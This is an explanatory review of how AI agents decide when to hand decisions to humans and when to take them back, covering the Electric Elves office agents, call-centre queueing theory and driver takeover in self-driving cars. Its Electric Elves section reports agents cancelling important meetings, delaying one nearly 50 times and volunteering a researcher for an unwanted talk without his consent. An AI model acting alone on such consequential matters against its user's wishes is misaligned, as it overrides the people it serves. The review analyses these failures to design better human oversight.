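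Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same rule for people on hold to a call centre who cannot see how many callers are ahead of them. The caller takes the agent's place, and the value of being served replaces the quality gap. A caller should hang up when the response rate, which queueing theorists call the hazard rate, equals the cost of waiting per minute divided by the value of the service. In a standard queue the hazard rate never falls during the wait, so if the cost per minute is constant, callers who don't get through immediately should either hang up at once or hold for ever. Real callers don't behave like this. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers gave up when the wait was 15 seconds and 69% when it was 30.

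Scerri and colleagues' first lemma is that the agent should have a time limit if, at some moment, the wait cost it still expects from leaving the decision with the human exceeds the quality gap. They also conclude that an agent that was right to hand over should leave the decision with the human indefinitely if the wait cost does not accelerate and the response rate is constant. A faster-rising wait cost, a smaller quality gap and a lower response rate each favour taking the decision back.

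The lemma's printed formula needs adjusting once the agent has started waiting, because it weights future wait costs by the probabilities at the time of the handoff. An agent that has waited an hour has to use the probabilities given an hour of silence, which means dividing by the chance that the human would be silent for that long. For the slow user and the steady cost, the printed formula gives an expected further cost of about −32 after an hour, which would mean that waiting longer lowers the total cost. If the agent divides by the 37% chance of silence before subtracting the cost already incurred, it gets 120, the same as at the start.

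Newer models often keep the constant rate. In Wang and colleagues' model, the expected remaining wait for a human stays the same however long a language-model agent has already waited, but the agent can keep searching for the answer while it waits.

### When the human may not be there

The calculations so far have assumed full availability, because with a constant response rate every human eventually replies. Suppose instead that there is a 0.2 probability that the user is absent and will never reply, and that otherwise the user replies in five minutes on average. The wait cost is still 2 a minute and the gap 30.

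After t minutes of silence, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user is present as

0.8 × e^(−0.2t) / [0.8 × e^(−0.2t) + 0.2].

If the user has not yet replied, the probability that they are present is 80% at the start, 60% after five minutes and 33% after 10.4 minutes. Only a user who is present can reply, so the response rate at any point in the wait is 0.2 per minute times this probability. The rate falls throughout the wait, although nothing about the user has changed.

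The take-back rule still holds with this falling rate in place of r. The agent should take the decision back when 2 = 30 × 0.2 × P(present). The probability that the user is present has then fallen to one third, which happens after about 10.4 minutes. If the user were certain to be present, the agent should wait indefinitely.

The possibility that the user is away also cuts the value of the handoff from 20 to about 9.8. If an agent overlooked this possibility and waited indefinitely, its losses would grow without limit whenever the user was away. Even if it gave up after an hour, it would do about 8 worse on average than if it had decided at once.

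The agent should take the decision back when its belief that the user is present falls to one third, whatever that belief was at the start. The starting belief affects only how long this takes, which is 26 minutes if the chance of absence is 1% and 3.5 minutes if it is 50%. If the chance of absence is above two thirds, the agent should not hand over at all. The chance of absence also matters when the wait cost accelerates. In the earlier example, a 20% chance shortens the limit for the fast user from 17 minutes to about 11.

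Mandelbaum and Shimkin changed their call-centre model in the same way to explain why callers hang up partway through a wait. They gave each caller some chance of landing, without knowing it, in a faulty position where nobody would ever answer. A caller who has waited a long time then has reason to suspect a fault, and hanging up can be rational. They found a real example in Palm's early work on telephone delays, which included data from exchanges around Stockholm where callers who had misdialled often heard no ringing tone and could have waited forever.

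Accelerating costs alone are enough to limit the wait. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004) showed this in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* for callers with no chance of a fault. They also showed that the point where the two sides of the rule are equal may be the worst time to stop. It is the best time only if the expected gain from waiting is above the marginal wait cost just before that point and below it just after.

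The difference matters when the response rate is rising. Suppose the user is certainly present but is on a phone call that will last another five minutes, and will then take five minutes on average to reply. The agent loses a steady 2 a minute while it waits, so it loses 10 during the call, when there is no chance of a reply. After that, waiting is worth 20, so the handoff gains 10 overall. An agent that looked only a minute ahead would see no chance of a reply and take the decision back at once. The agent should take it back at once only if the call will last more than ten minutes. A driver who needs several seconds to look up and take the wheel also has a rising response rate.

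### Paying for more time

So far, the agent could only wait or decide. A D action lets it push the meeting back, which makes further waiting cheaper. Suppose the agent does this at time Δ, gaining v minutes at a price of d. The wait cost already incurred, W(Δ), remains. From then on, the cost rises as it would have done v minutes earlier, so the total cost by a later time t is

C(t) = W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v) + d.

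The expected utility of HDA therefore has three parts, for a reply before the schedule change, a reply after it, and no reply by T:

EU(HDA) = ∫₀^Δ f(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫_Δ^T f(t) × [Q_H(t) − C(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − C(T)].

By the second lemma, a D action is worthwhile if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its own cost. Scerri and colleagues found that D actions are most valuable when the response rate is neither very high nor very low. The earlier meeting example, with a gap of 30 and an accelerating wait cost, shows why. Suppose the agent can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes when it hands over control. This cuts the marginal wait cost to a twentieth of what it would have been, and the agent chooses a new time limit accordingly. The table gives the expected gain over deciding at once, before subtracting the cost of the D action.

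| Average reply time | Gain without the change | Gain with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| 5 minutes | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| 20 minutes | 7.2 | 18.6 |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 4 hours | 0 | 1.0 |

A user who replies within a minute or so would have answered before the wait did much harm, so the extra quarter of an hour adds almost nothing. A user who takes four hours probably won't reply in the extra time either. Moving the meeting is worth most, about 11, for the user who takes 20 minutes, because the agent would probably get a reply that it would otherwise probably miss. If moving the meeting inconveniences the other attendees by 5, the agent should do it only in the two cases where replies take 20 minutes or an hour on average.

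A schedule change is useful only if the cost of waiting rises faster the longer the agent waits. If the cost rises by 2 a minute before and after the change, the agent incurs the cost of the change and still loses 2 a minute.

The third lemma is that any number of D actions can be optimal, depending on the wait cost, reply times and decision qualities. For the user who takes 20 minutes to reply, the first 15-minute delay adds about 11, the second 6, the third 2.8 and the fourth 1.3. The agent should therefore use two D actions if each subtracts 5, and three if each subtracts 2. Each D action adds less than the one before because the wait cost is already growing more slowly, which leaves less to save. Later D actions usually subtract more as well, since people mind a third postponement more than the first. After the deadline, D actions are worthless because the wait cost has stopped rising.

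Longer strategies are therefore sometimes better than short ones. Scerri and colleagues tested how often by generating random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In each problem, one decision-maker was an agent that could decide instantly but less well than the others, and the wait cost accelerated at a rate that varied between problems. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of the problems, and it usually had fewer than eight actions.

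When the wait cost rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When it rose quickly, the agent usually did best to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then decide itself. Strategies with more transfers were mostly useful between these extremes, but they were also less sensitive to the conditions. For example, when the wait cost rose quickly and replies were slow, a strategy that handed the decision over, postponed it, handed it over again and finally took it back lost much less than waiting indefinitely.

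## How well did this work in the first deployed system?

Transfer-of-control strategies were a response to failures in a working system, Electric Elves, which ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from 1 June 2000. In *Electric Elves* (2002), Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues wrote that they believed it was the first system of agents to handle routine tasks inside a human organization. Nine of its roughly 15 agents each acted for one member of a research group. The group called these agents Fridays, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday tracked its user's whereabouts using a calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. It moved meetings when the user was running late, put the user forward to give talks, and ordered lunch.

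### The version that learned from its users

The first Fridays copied CAP, an earlier scheduling assistant that learned its user's preferences from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the meeting time, the number of attendees and the user's location. It asked what the user wanted to do and whether it could make similar decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a recommendation. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should check with the user first.

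*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial of this approach with five people and gives results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making errors after its first ten meetings, and that user let it act alone every time. The other user tended to choose something different for each meeting. That agent kept making errors, and its user gave it no autonomy. The users' trust was sensible in both cases, but the trial only counted errors, so wrongly cancelling a meeting counted the same as wrongly delaying it by five minutes.

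A different problem appeared first. When the second tree called for a handoff, Friday waited indefinitely for the user's reply while the other attendees sat in the meeting room with no word. The developers added a time limit, so that if the user had not replied after five minutes, Friday did whatever the first tree recommended. This is H(5)A in the notation of the last section. The time limit helped, but Scerri and colleagues recorded four serious failures when the system went into continuous use.

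- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and it had to choose something.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had asked him first, but he didn't reply in time, and the rule it fell back on was wrong.

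The time limit ended the waiting but did not improve the decision that followed. When Pynadath and Tambe did not respond in time, the agents had to make a choice they had correctly learned to leave to their users.

Five minutes was also far too short for some questions. If users respond at a constant rate, the average reply times given earlier imply a 63% chance of a reply within five minutes at a workstation and 8% on a Palm. Users took about two days on average to say whether they would give a talk, so the chance for that question was 0.2%, and H(5)A was almost the same as never asking. A longer limit would have caught more replies, but it would also have kept attendees waiting longer before a meeting. Scerri and colleagues calculated that H(5)A does well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the agent's.

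The 50 delays had another cause, which was that a decision tree uses only the present situation. Friday applied its rule correctly each time, and any one of the delays might have been what the user would have chosen. But the tree could not compare one long delay with a series of short ones that added up to about four hours, and it did not account for the nuisance to everyone who had to keep changing their plans. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all these cases, but only from a very large number of examples. Those examples would have come from mistakes that the users had to live through.

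### The MDP that replaced it

The second version planned ahead with an MDP. Each of the 2,800 states mentioned earlier specified, for a given meeting, who held the decision, whether the user had replied, the original start time, the time left until the current start time, the meeting's status and the user's location. In each state, Friday could ask the user (a handoff), wait, delay the meeting by one of several amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend.

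The outcome of "ask" or "wait" depended on the probability that the user would reply. If each step lasts a minute, the probability of a reply in any given step is 18% for a user at a workstation and 1.7% for a user with only a Palm. (Like the first lemma, the printed formula omits the division by the probability that the user has not yet replied.) A reply ends the process with the user's decision. Otherwise, the process moves to a state one minute later in which the user still holds the decision. The MDP also included the probability that the user would move in the next interval, for example from the office to the meeting room. In the model, a delay instantly changed a meeting due in five minutes to one due in twenty.

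The reward was a weighted sum of several terms.

| Term | How it worked |
|---|---|
| The user's reply | A gain when the user made the decision |
| The meeting itself | A gain if the meeting took place, and a further gain if the user was there |
| Attendees' time | A loss that depended on how late the user would arrive |
| Moving the meeting | A loss that depended on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start |
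| Contacting the user | A loss that was larger for a mobile phone message than for a dialog box |

The agent, Friday, could delay a meeting at most three times because the loss became infinite at the fourth delay. Users could also forbid particular actions.

Chalupsky and colleagues trace one of the resulting policies for a user who has not turned up as a meeting approaches. If the meeting is at 3:00, the agent asks the user at 2:55, waits at 3:00, and delays the meeting by 15 minutes at 3:05. It follows a different branch of the policy if, for example, the user replies at 2:57 or arrives at 3:02.

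The reward terms explain this sequence. At 2:55 nobody is waiting yet, so a handoff does little harm beyond interrupting the user. By 3:00 Friday has already interrupted the user, who may still reply or walk in. At 3:05 people are in the room losing time. Announcing that the user is coming would probably be wrong, and cancelling would lose the value of the meeting. A 15-minute delay carries some penalty, but it leaves the decision with the user and gives them time to reply or arrive. The old version could fall back on a delay only if its tree happened to recommend one.

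### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of these meetings were rescheduled, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Of the meetings delayed for each user, the agent usually delayed at least half on its own.

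Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals for what seems to be the same period. They count 1,128 monitored meetings, of which agents rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Only a quarter of the meetings moved, and agents made four fifths of the changes. Neither paper explains the difference. By either count, the agents made many decisions alone and people still stepped in often. The totals don't show how many of the agents' delays the users would have wanted.

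The group found the system useful, and its members almost stopped emailing each other to say they would be late. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how Tambe went to collect a visitor from the airport and got stuck in traffic. His agent worked out from the GPS signal that he would miss a meeting and had it postponed without any action from him.

The reward did not account for some of the system's drawbacks. Some users started arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because the agents posted their locations on a web page. In their retrospective, *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

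Scerri and colleagues mainly emphasize that none of the four early failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon. They attribute the improvement to how the MDP compares strategies. A wrong cancellation carried a large loss, so Friday asked before cancelling. One long delay had a higher expected utility than many short ones. When the user didn't respond and Friday's own guess was poor, it could gain more time.

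This is reasonable evidence that the second version was better than the first, but weak evidence about why. The new reward ruled out a fourth delay, so Friday could not have delayed a meeting 50 times however badly it planned. A decision tree with the same cap, and a rule against cancelling without the user's consent, would also have prevented three of the four failures. Nobody tested such a version, and the group did not run the old and new systems side by side. The improvement may have come as much from stating that some mistakes are much worse than others as from planning ahead.

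The users were also unusually sympathetic. USC Viterbi describes the group as using "themselves as guinea pigs". Tambe and Pynadath, whose meetings the first version had cancelled, helped design the second. People who build an agent know when to expect trouble from it, and they can change a setting that annoys them. Ordinary office workers might have been less patient or ignored the agents' questions more often.

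### Did the policies match the theory?

Scerri and colleagues also used their equations to calculate what simple strategies should be worth in this office, assuming the user stays in one place, and compared the results with the strategies the MDP chose. Some of their figures are below, in the letter notation of the last section.

| Meeting | User | A | H | HA | HDA | MDP's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
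| Small, user active | In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Large, user passive | In the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, user passive | Away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

For a small meeting with the user in the office, handing over the decision is worth 27 more than acting alone, provided that Friday takes it back in time. If Friday never takes it back, handing over is far worse than acting alone. For a large meeting with the user away, handing over gains nothing even with the best time limit, because a reply is unlikely and many people are waiting.

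The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that the wait cost grows exponentially. No meeting outcome is 200 quadrillion times as bad as another, so the sizes of the losses mean very little. The ranking is believable, though, since nobody should wait forever while a room full of people sits idle.

In four of the six cases that Scerri and colleagues compared, the MDP delayed the meeting twice before asking anyone, because its uncertainty might fall in the meantime. The simpler equations don't cover these opening delays. Apart from them, the MDP chose the best strategy in the table or one that tied for best. This agreement suggests that the planner was solving the problem its designers intended. It can't show that they described the office correctly, because the equations and the MDP rely on similar guesses about costs and reply times.

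Both also assume every reply is correct. People who are running late often underestimate how late they will be, so the true value of HA is probably lower than 41.9. Friday may therefore sometimes have asked when it should have used its own estimate.

The random problems in the last section suggest that longer strategies are useful outside this office too, but those problems also had accelerating wait costs.

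### Why requests peaked at intermediate costs

Scerri and colleagues then changed the weights in the reward one at a time and counted the states in which the best action was to ask the user. The count rose and then fell as they increased the penalty for moving a meeting, and again as they increased the penalty for keeping attendees waiting. The two peaks have different causes, and the researchers knew of no earlier report of this pattern.

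A small example shows both. Suppose the user has an even chance of being ten minutes late. Friday can leave the start time alone, delay the meeting, or ask. Asking adds 1 to the loss for the interruption and keeps the attendees waiting for one minute. Friday then delays the meeting only if the user will be late. The table gives the expected loss from each option.

| Cost of a delay | Cost of a minute of waiting | Leave the time alone | Ask | Delay | Best option |
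|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Delay |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | Ask |
| 16 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 16 | Leave |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Leave |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 11 | 10 | Delay |

Suppose first that a minute of waiting carries a penalty of 2. If the penalty for a delay is only 4, Friday can move the meeting without asking, because an unnecessary delay does little harm. If the penalty is 16, Friday can leave the time unchanged without asking. In both cases the user's answer would reduce the loss by only 2, which is less than the penalty of 3 for getting it. If the penalty for a delay is 10, moving the meeting and leaving it unchanged are equally good, the answer reduces the loss by 5, and Friday should ask. In the real policies, higher penalties for moving a meeting led Friday to delay less and to announce more often that the user would not attend.

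With the penalty for a delay still at 10, Friday's choice depends on the penalty for waiting. At 1 a minute, a mistake does little harm, so Friday can act alone. At 5 a minute, the user's answer would still save 5, as it did at 2 a minute, but getting the answer now carries a penalty of 6 instead of 3. That is more than the answer saves, so Friday acts alone, even though it has no more information about where the user is. In the real policies, a higher penalty for waiting made delays more common, but only for meetings that had already been moved twice, since the penalty for a third delay is normally too high to be worthwhile.

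Past a certain point, raising the penalty for mistakes makes the agent consult its user less often, so a designer who wants it to ask more can't rely on a higher penalty.

The experiments counted states in the policy rather than requests that people received, so a state that almost never occurs counted as much as one that occurs every day. The results also depend on weights that the designers set by hand. Small changes to the values used in Electric Elves made little difference to the policy, but small changes elsewhere in the range sometimes made a large difference, especially changes to the value of holding a meeting without the user. Longer average reply times could also cause an abrupt drop in requests, because the gap between Friday's decision quality and the user's often fell in a narrow range.

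### Where three lines of code were enough

The group also used agents to choose speakers for its research meetings. Each agent entered a bid saying whether its user was able and willing to give the talk, and an auctioneer agent decided when to close the bidding. If it waited, better bids might come in or the group's leader might choose someone, but the speaker would have less time to prepare. Moving the meeting was too disruptive to be useful.

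According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the agents chose the speaker in six of eight auctions between July and November 2000, once after only four people had bid. People chose the speaker in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. One winner's bid listed them as willing but unable to speak. The group accepted the result, though a human leader might have waited for a better bid.

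An MDP ran these auctions at first. But the meetings were much alike and bids arrived in a similar pattern each time, so the best strategy was always HA, in which the leader had a chance to choose and the agent closed the auction if the leader did not. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code that implemented HA and used the number of bids to estimate how good the agent's own choice would be. Meeting decisions were different because the user might be at a desk one minute and on the road the next, and a wait that was harmless for two colleagues was a problem for a full lecture room.

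They checked the replacement against the logs of three real auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining. The three lines of code would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. The MDP reacted more to each new bid, so its closing times differed slightly, by a few hours at most.

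## What if the human needs time to become ready?

A user can answer a question about a meeting as soon as it arrives, but a driver who has been watching a film while the car drove itself needs time to take over. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides the handoff into four phases: the driver perceives the request, works out what is happening on the road, decides what to do, and acts.

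A driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation. Feng (2026) imagines a car near roadworks that asks its driver to look ahead (*Human-Aware Agentic Driving*). The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the road layout or may just be cooperating. Looking, understanding, intending to act and being able to steer develop at different rates, so one is weak evidence of another. The car could ask which lane is open, but answering would take time and attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

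Zilberstein cites research showing that drivers who don't scan a curve five to eight seconds before they reach it fail to slow down enough. An agent that asks for help only when it can no longer cope has therefore waited too long. Two cars did this in the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, asking their drivers to take over about half a second before the cars left their lane.

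To ask sooner, the agent has to predict when it will need help. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes a planner that simulates a car's next decisions in a simplified model of the road and looks for situations the car can't handle reliably. If it finds one, it checks whether different decisions would avoid it, in which case the car may not need the driver.

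### Keeping a competent party in control

Zilberstein sorts semi-autonomous systems by whether their plans include the human. Type I systems leave the human out. The Curiosity rover, for example, enters a safe mode when it detects certain faults and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. Type II systems plan for what people might do and account for the uncertainty in it, like a robot vacuum cleaner that texts its owner to ask to be carried to the next floor.

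Both types need to avoid dead ends, which are states from which the system can't reach its goal even with human help. For example, a rover might have a flat battery that it can't recharge. Zilberstein calls all other states live. A type II system is strong if it always stays in a safe state, given its assumptions about the human, and weak otherwise.

In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) turned this into a planning model. Each state records the situation and who is in control, and each action specifies a move and who should be in control afterwards. The designer lists who is able to act in each situation, whereas competence-aware systems learn such limits from experience. A state is live if the party in control is on the list for that situation. In their driving example, the human is able to act in every situation,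 but the car is able to act only on well-mapped roads.

If an action asks for a change of control, the current party carries out the move while the handoff is under way. The probability of each outcome is then

P(next situation, given who is acting now) × P(next party in control, given the request).

The model treats every state that isn't live as a dead end, so a car in control on a road it can't drive will never reach its destination. The planner therefore has to arrange handoffs before such roads begin.

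### Choosing the alerts

The second probability comes from a small POMDP, which Wray describes in full in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019). The hidden part of its state is what the human is doing, such as reading or watching the road. The agent knows the rest of the state: the seconds remaining, the last message it sent, and how long ago it sent it. It updates its belief about what the human is doing using noisy evidence from sensors such as an eye tracker.

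Every second, the agent can send a message, stay silent or abort the handoff. Each message carries a penalty, and silence carries almost none. A blinking light is mildly annoying but easy to miss, while a continuous alarm is effective but unpleasant. The agent might therefore start with a light, speak to the driver if the eye tracker suggests they are still reading, and sound the alarm only when time is short.

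The agent receives a large penalty if it aborts, by pulling over, while the driver still has time to respond, but no penalty if the time has run out. If it neither hands over control nor pulls over, it receives the largest penalty repeatedly. Under the best policy, the agent therefore always pulls over if the driver hasn't taken control when time runs out.

### Planning a route around the driver

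A second planner, the route planner, chooses the next road at each junction and who should be driving at the end of it. It solves a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP whose aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. If the choice requires a handoff, the travel time along the road becomes the time limit for the alerts. Wray solves the alert POMDP in advance, simulates it many times, and counts how often the human takes over and how often the car pulls over. The route planner uses these frequencies as its handoff probabilities. If a road is too short for a reliable handoff, the planner can start the handoff on an earlier road or choose another route.

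The two planners are separate because routes take minutes and handoffs take seconds. Route planning on the Pittsburgh map needs only 198 states. Modelling every second of every possible handoff as well would multiply that by 387, giving a POMDP with about 76,000 states. Separating the planners loses little if the driver's response to an alert barely depends on where the car is going.

Wray proves that this system is strong. The car pulls over if time runs out before the human takes control, so it never enters a road it can't drive. Once parked, it can keep asking the human to take over, and each request has some chance of success. The human can drive from anywhere to the destination, so the car eventually gets there, with a competent party in control throughout.

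The proof assumes that the car can always pull over, which isn't true in a narrow tunnel. It also assumes that a human who has control always goes exactly where the plan says. A handoff to a distracted driver therefore counts as a success, the same as a handoff to one who has studied the road. The proof guarantees who will have control, but it doesn't guarantee that they will drive well. Zilberstein had said that a realistic model should include human errors as well as delays, but this one includes only the delays.

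Wray and colleagues tested the planner on real road maps of ten cities, with 100 simulated trips in each. The car could drive itself only on main roads with a speed limit of at least 30. The human alone could reach the destination in all ten cities, the car alone in three, and the two together in all ten. The table gives half of the results.

| City | Human alone | Car alone | Together | Share of the driving open to the car that it did |
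|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 146 s | 232 s | 154 s | 46% |
| Boston | 136 s | Can't arrive | 140 s | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 s | Can't arrive | 142 s | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 120 s | Can't arrive | 120 s | 42% |
| Seattle | 111 s | 138 s | 111 s | 0% |

Across the ten cities, trips averaged 150 seconds when both the human and the car could drive and 139 when only the human could, and the car did about half of the driving it could have done. The extra time is puzzling because the dissertation's cost function counts only travel time, and a human who can drive every road never needs a slower route. The tests presumably also rewarded letting the car drive.

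The experiments used real maps but simulated drivers. Wray also connected the alert model to a driving simulator built around a real car, where a person received a request while reading, but reports no measurements from it.

### Planning when to ask for attention

Two other models let the agent build up the human's attention before it needs a handoff. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) introduced mixed MDPs, whose state includes the supervisor's level of attention. Attention can rise by only one level per step, and the supervisor can steer only at the highest level but can return control to the robot at any time. The cost function depends on the attention level, so the plan uses as little attention as possible.

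Suppose the highest attention level is 3 and the supervisor starts at 0. The robot must then start asking at least three steps before it reaches difficult ground, and should start even earlier if the supervisor may refuse, which the model allows. If each request succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of full attention is 51% after three steps and 94% after five.

Mouaddib and colleagues illustrated the model with a robot that takes pictures at three places on a 7 × 7 grid with some cluttered areas. They also tried it on a real robot, which drove itself through the open areas and asked an operator for help in the cluttered ones. They don't report how much the early requests improved the robot's performance.

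Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, model the operator's attention as a separate MDP and weigh the attention used against the chance of completing the task. They write the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit the first region, then the second, and always avoid the obstacles". Their method finds Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on the other. A user chooses among them by weighting the two objectives.

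In one example, a robot arm has to put a small object and a large one into a box. The robot succeeds on 85% of its attempts with the small object and 50% with the large one, while the operator succeeds on 95% and 75%. The operator therefore saves far more time on the large object, where the average number of attempts falls from 2 to 1.33, than on the small one, where it falls from 1.18 to 1.05.

If only speed matters, the robot asks for the operator's attention immediately and lets them do as much as possible. If only effort matters, it does everything itself. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for effort, it loses little by asking for attention early, because it starts on the small object in the meantime. It then hands over the large object. If the small one is still there, the operator makes one attempt at it while the robot releases their attention.

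Both of these models assume that the agent can observe how attentive the human is. This is reasonable if an operator acknowledges requests on a screen, but less so if a driver is looking at the road while thinking about something else. Wray and colleagues use a POMDP for this reason. Fu and Topcu also assume that the operator performs equally well when tired or bored, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

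### How long drivers take

All of these models need an estimate of how quickly people become ready. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. In one analysis they cite, of 520 cases from the literature, the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The drivers testing manufacturers' cars may have been watching the road more closely than people in experiments who had been given something else to do.

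Takeover times are skewed to the right, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. Most experiments give drivers a fixed time budget, which is the time between the request and the car reaching its limits. Seven seconds is a common choice, although some studies in the review found that this leaves drivers with a poor understanding of the situation. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

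Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for the driver to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. In the studies that recommended a time budget, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time. They also warn against asking too early, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

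People who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that reaction time and eyes on the road are weak predictors of how well someone drives in the first few seconds. One earlier attempt to distinguish good from bad control over three seconds had an F1 score of 64%, where 100% means no misses and no false alarms.

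Sun and colleagues tested 41 drivers in a real car cockpit surrounded by projection screens. The simulated car approached roadworks at 100 km/h while the drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. They took over by pressing the brake, and then had to slow down and change lanes. The researchers modeled a driver who misjudges distances, overreacts to objects that approach fast, and acts after a delay. Their model continually re-estimates these weaknesses from the driver's steering and pedal movements, and predicts what the driver will do next. It detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions with fixed settings. The drivers were all between 20 and 35 and faced one type of hazard, so the model might do less well with older drivers or on other roads. Even so, the study is a good reason to doubt any planner that assumes drivers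 are competent as soon as they press the brake.

### An early request or a planned stop

Suppose drivers need at least four seconds after taking over to deal with a hazard, which is the minimum buffer that one study in the review found. A seven-second warning is then too short for any driver who needs more than three seconds to take over. A designer who used only the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds might miss this, because 2.72 + 4 is less than 7.

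To find out how many drivers are not ready, we need the whole distribution of takeover times. A constant response rate is a poor choice because it makes a takeover most likely in the first instant. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, it implies that 17% of drivers take over within half a second. In *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem, since cars in their traffic model must wait a few seconds before switching between automated and manual driving. They divide the wait into a chain of short stages, each with a constant rate. The total wait then follows an Erlang distribution, which clusters more tightly around its mean as the number of stages grows.

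The four phases of a takeover can serve as the stages. If each takes 0.68 seconds on average, the chance that a driver has not taken over after t seconds is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t / 0.68.

Less than 1% of drivers now take over within half a second. With a seven-second budget, drivers have three seconds to take over, and 36% fail to do so.

This still assumes that all drivers are alike. The overall mean would still be 2.72 seconds if nine out of ten drivers took 2 seconds on average and the tenth took 9.2.

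| Time budget | Not ready, all drivers alike | Not ready, one in ten slow |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 36% | 23% |
| 10 seconds | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| 12 seconds | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| 16 seconds | Almost none | 2.4% |

If all drivers are alike, a ten-second budget leaves 2.4% of them unready. If one in ten is slow, the budget must be 16 seconds to keep the unready share that low, because almost everyone who isn't ready after ten seconds belongs to the slow group. The real figures might be worse, since drivers tend to take longer when they have more time.

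The car could also plan to stop. Suppose the loss is 1 for interrupting the driver with a request, 20 for the delay and the risk of a collision from behind if the car stops, and 1,000 on average for reaching the hazard with an unready driver. The car needs eight seconds to stop. One in ten drivers is slow, and the car has no information about which ones.

| Plan | Chance of a stop | Chance of an unready driver | Expected loss |
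|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 7 seconds ahead | 0 | 23% | 233 |
| Ask 10 seconds ahead | 0 | 7.5% | 76 |
| Ask 16 seconds ahead | 0 | 2.4% | 25 |
| Stop without asking | 100% | 0 | 20 |
| Ask 10 seconds ahead, stop if there is no takeover after 2 seconds | 49% | 0 | 11 |
| Ask 16 seconds ahead, stop if there is no takeover after 8 seconds | 5.4% | 0 | 2 |

Stopping without asking is better than any plan that relies entirely on the driver, even the one that asks 16 seconds ahead. The best plan is to ask early and stop if the driver isn't ready in time. Asking earlier then helps in a different way, by making stops rare.

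The car will sometimes ask for a driver early because of a hazard that turns out not to need one. If this happens with nine out of ten requests made at 16 seconds, the car interrupts the driver needlessly nine times for each real hazard, and the loss per real hazard rises from 2 to 11. If the car's forecasts are much more accurate at ten seconds, waiting until then to ask would lead to about the same loss, although the car would have to stop about half the time.

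## What do the models assume about the human's availability and accuracy?

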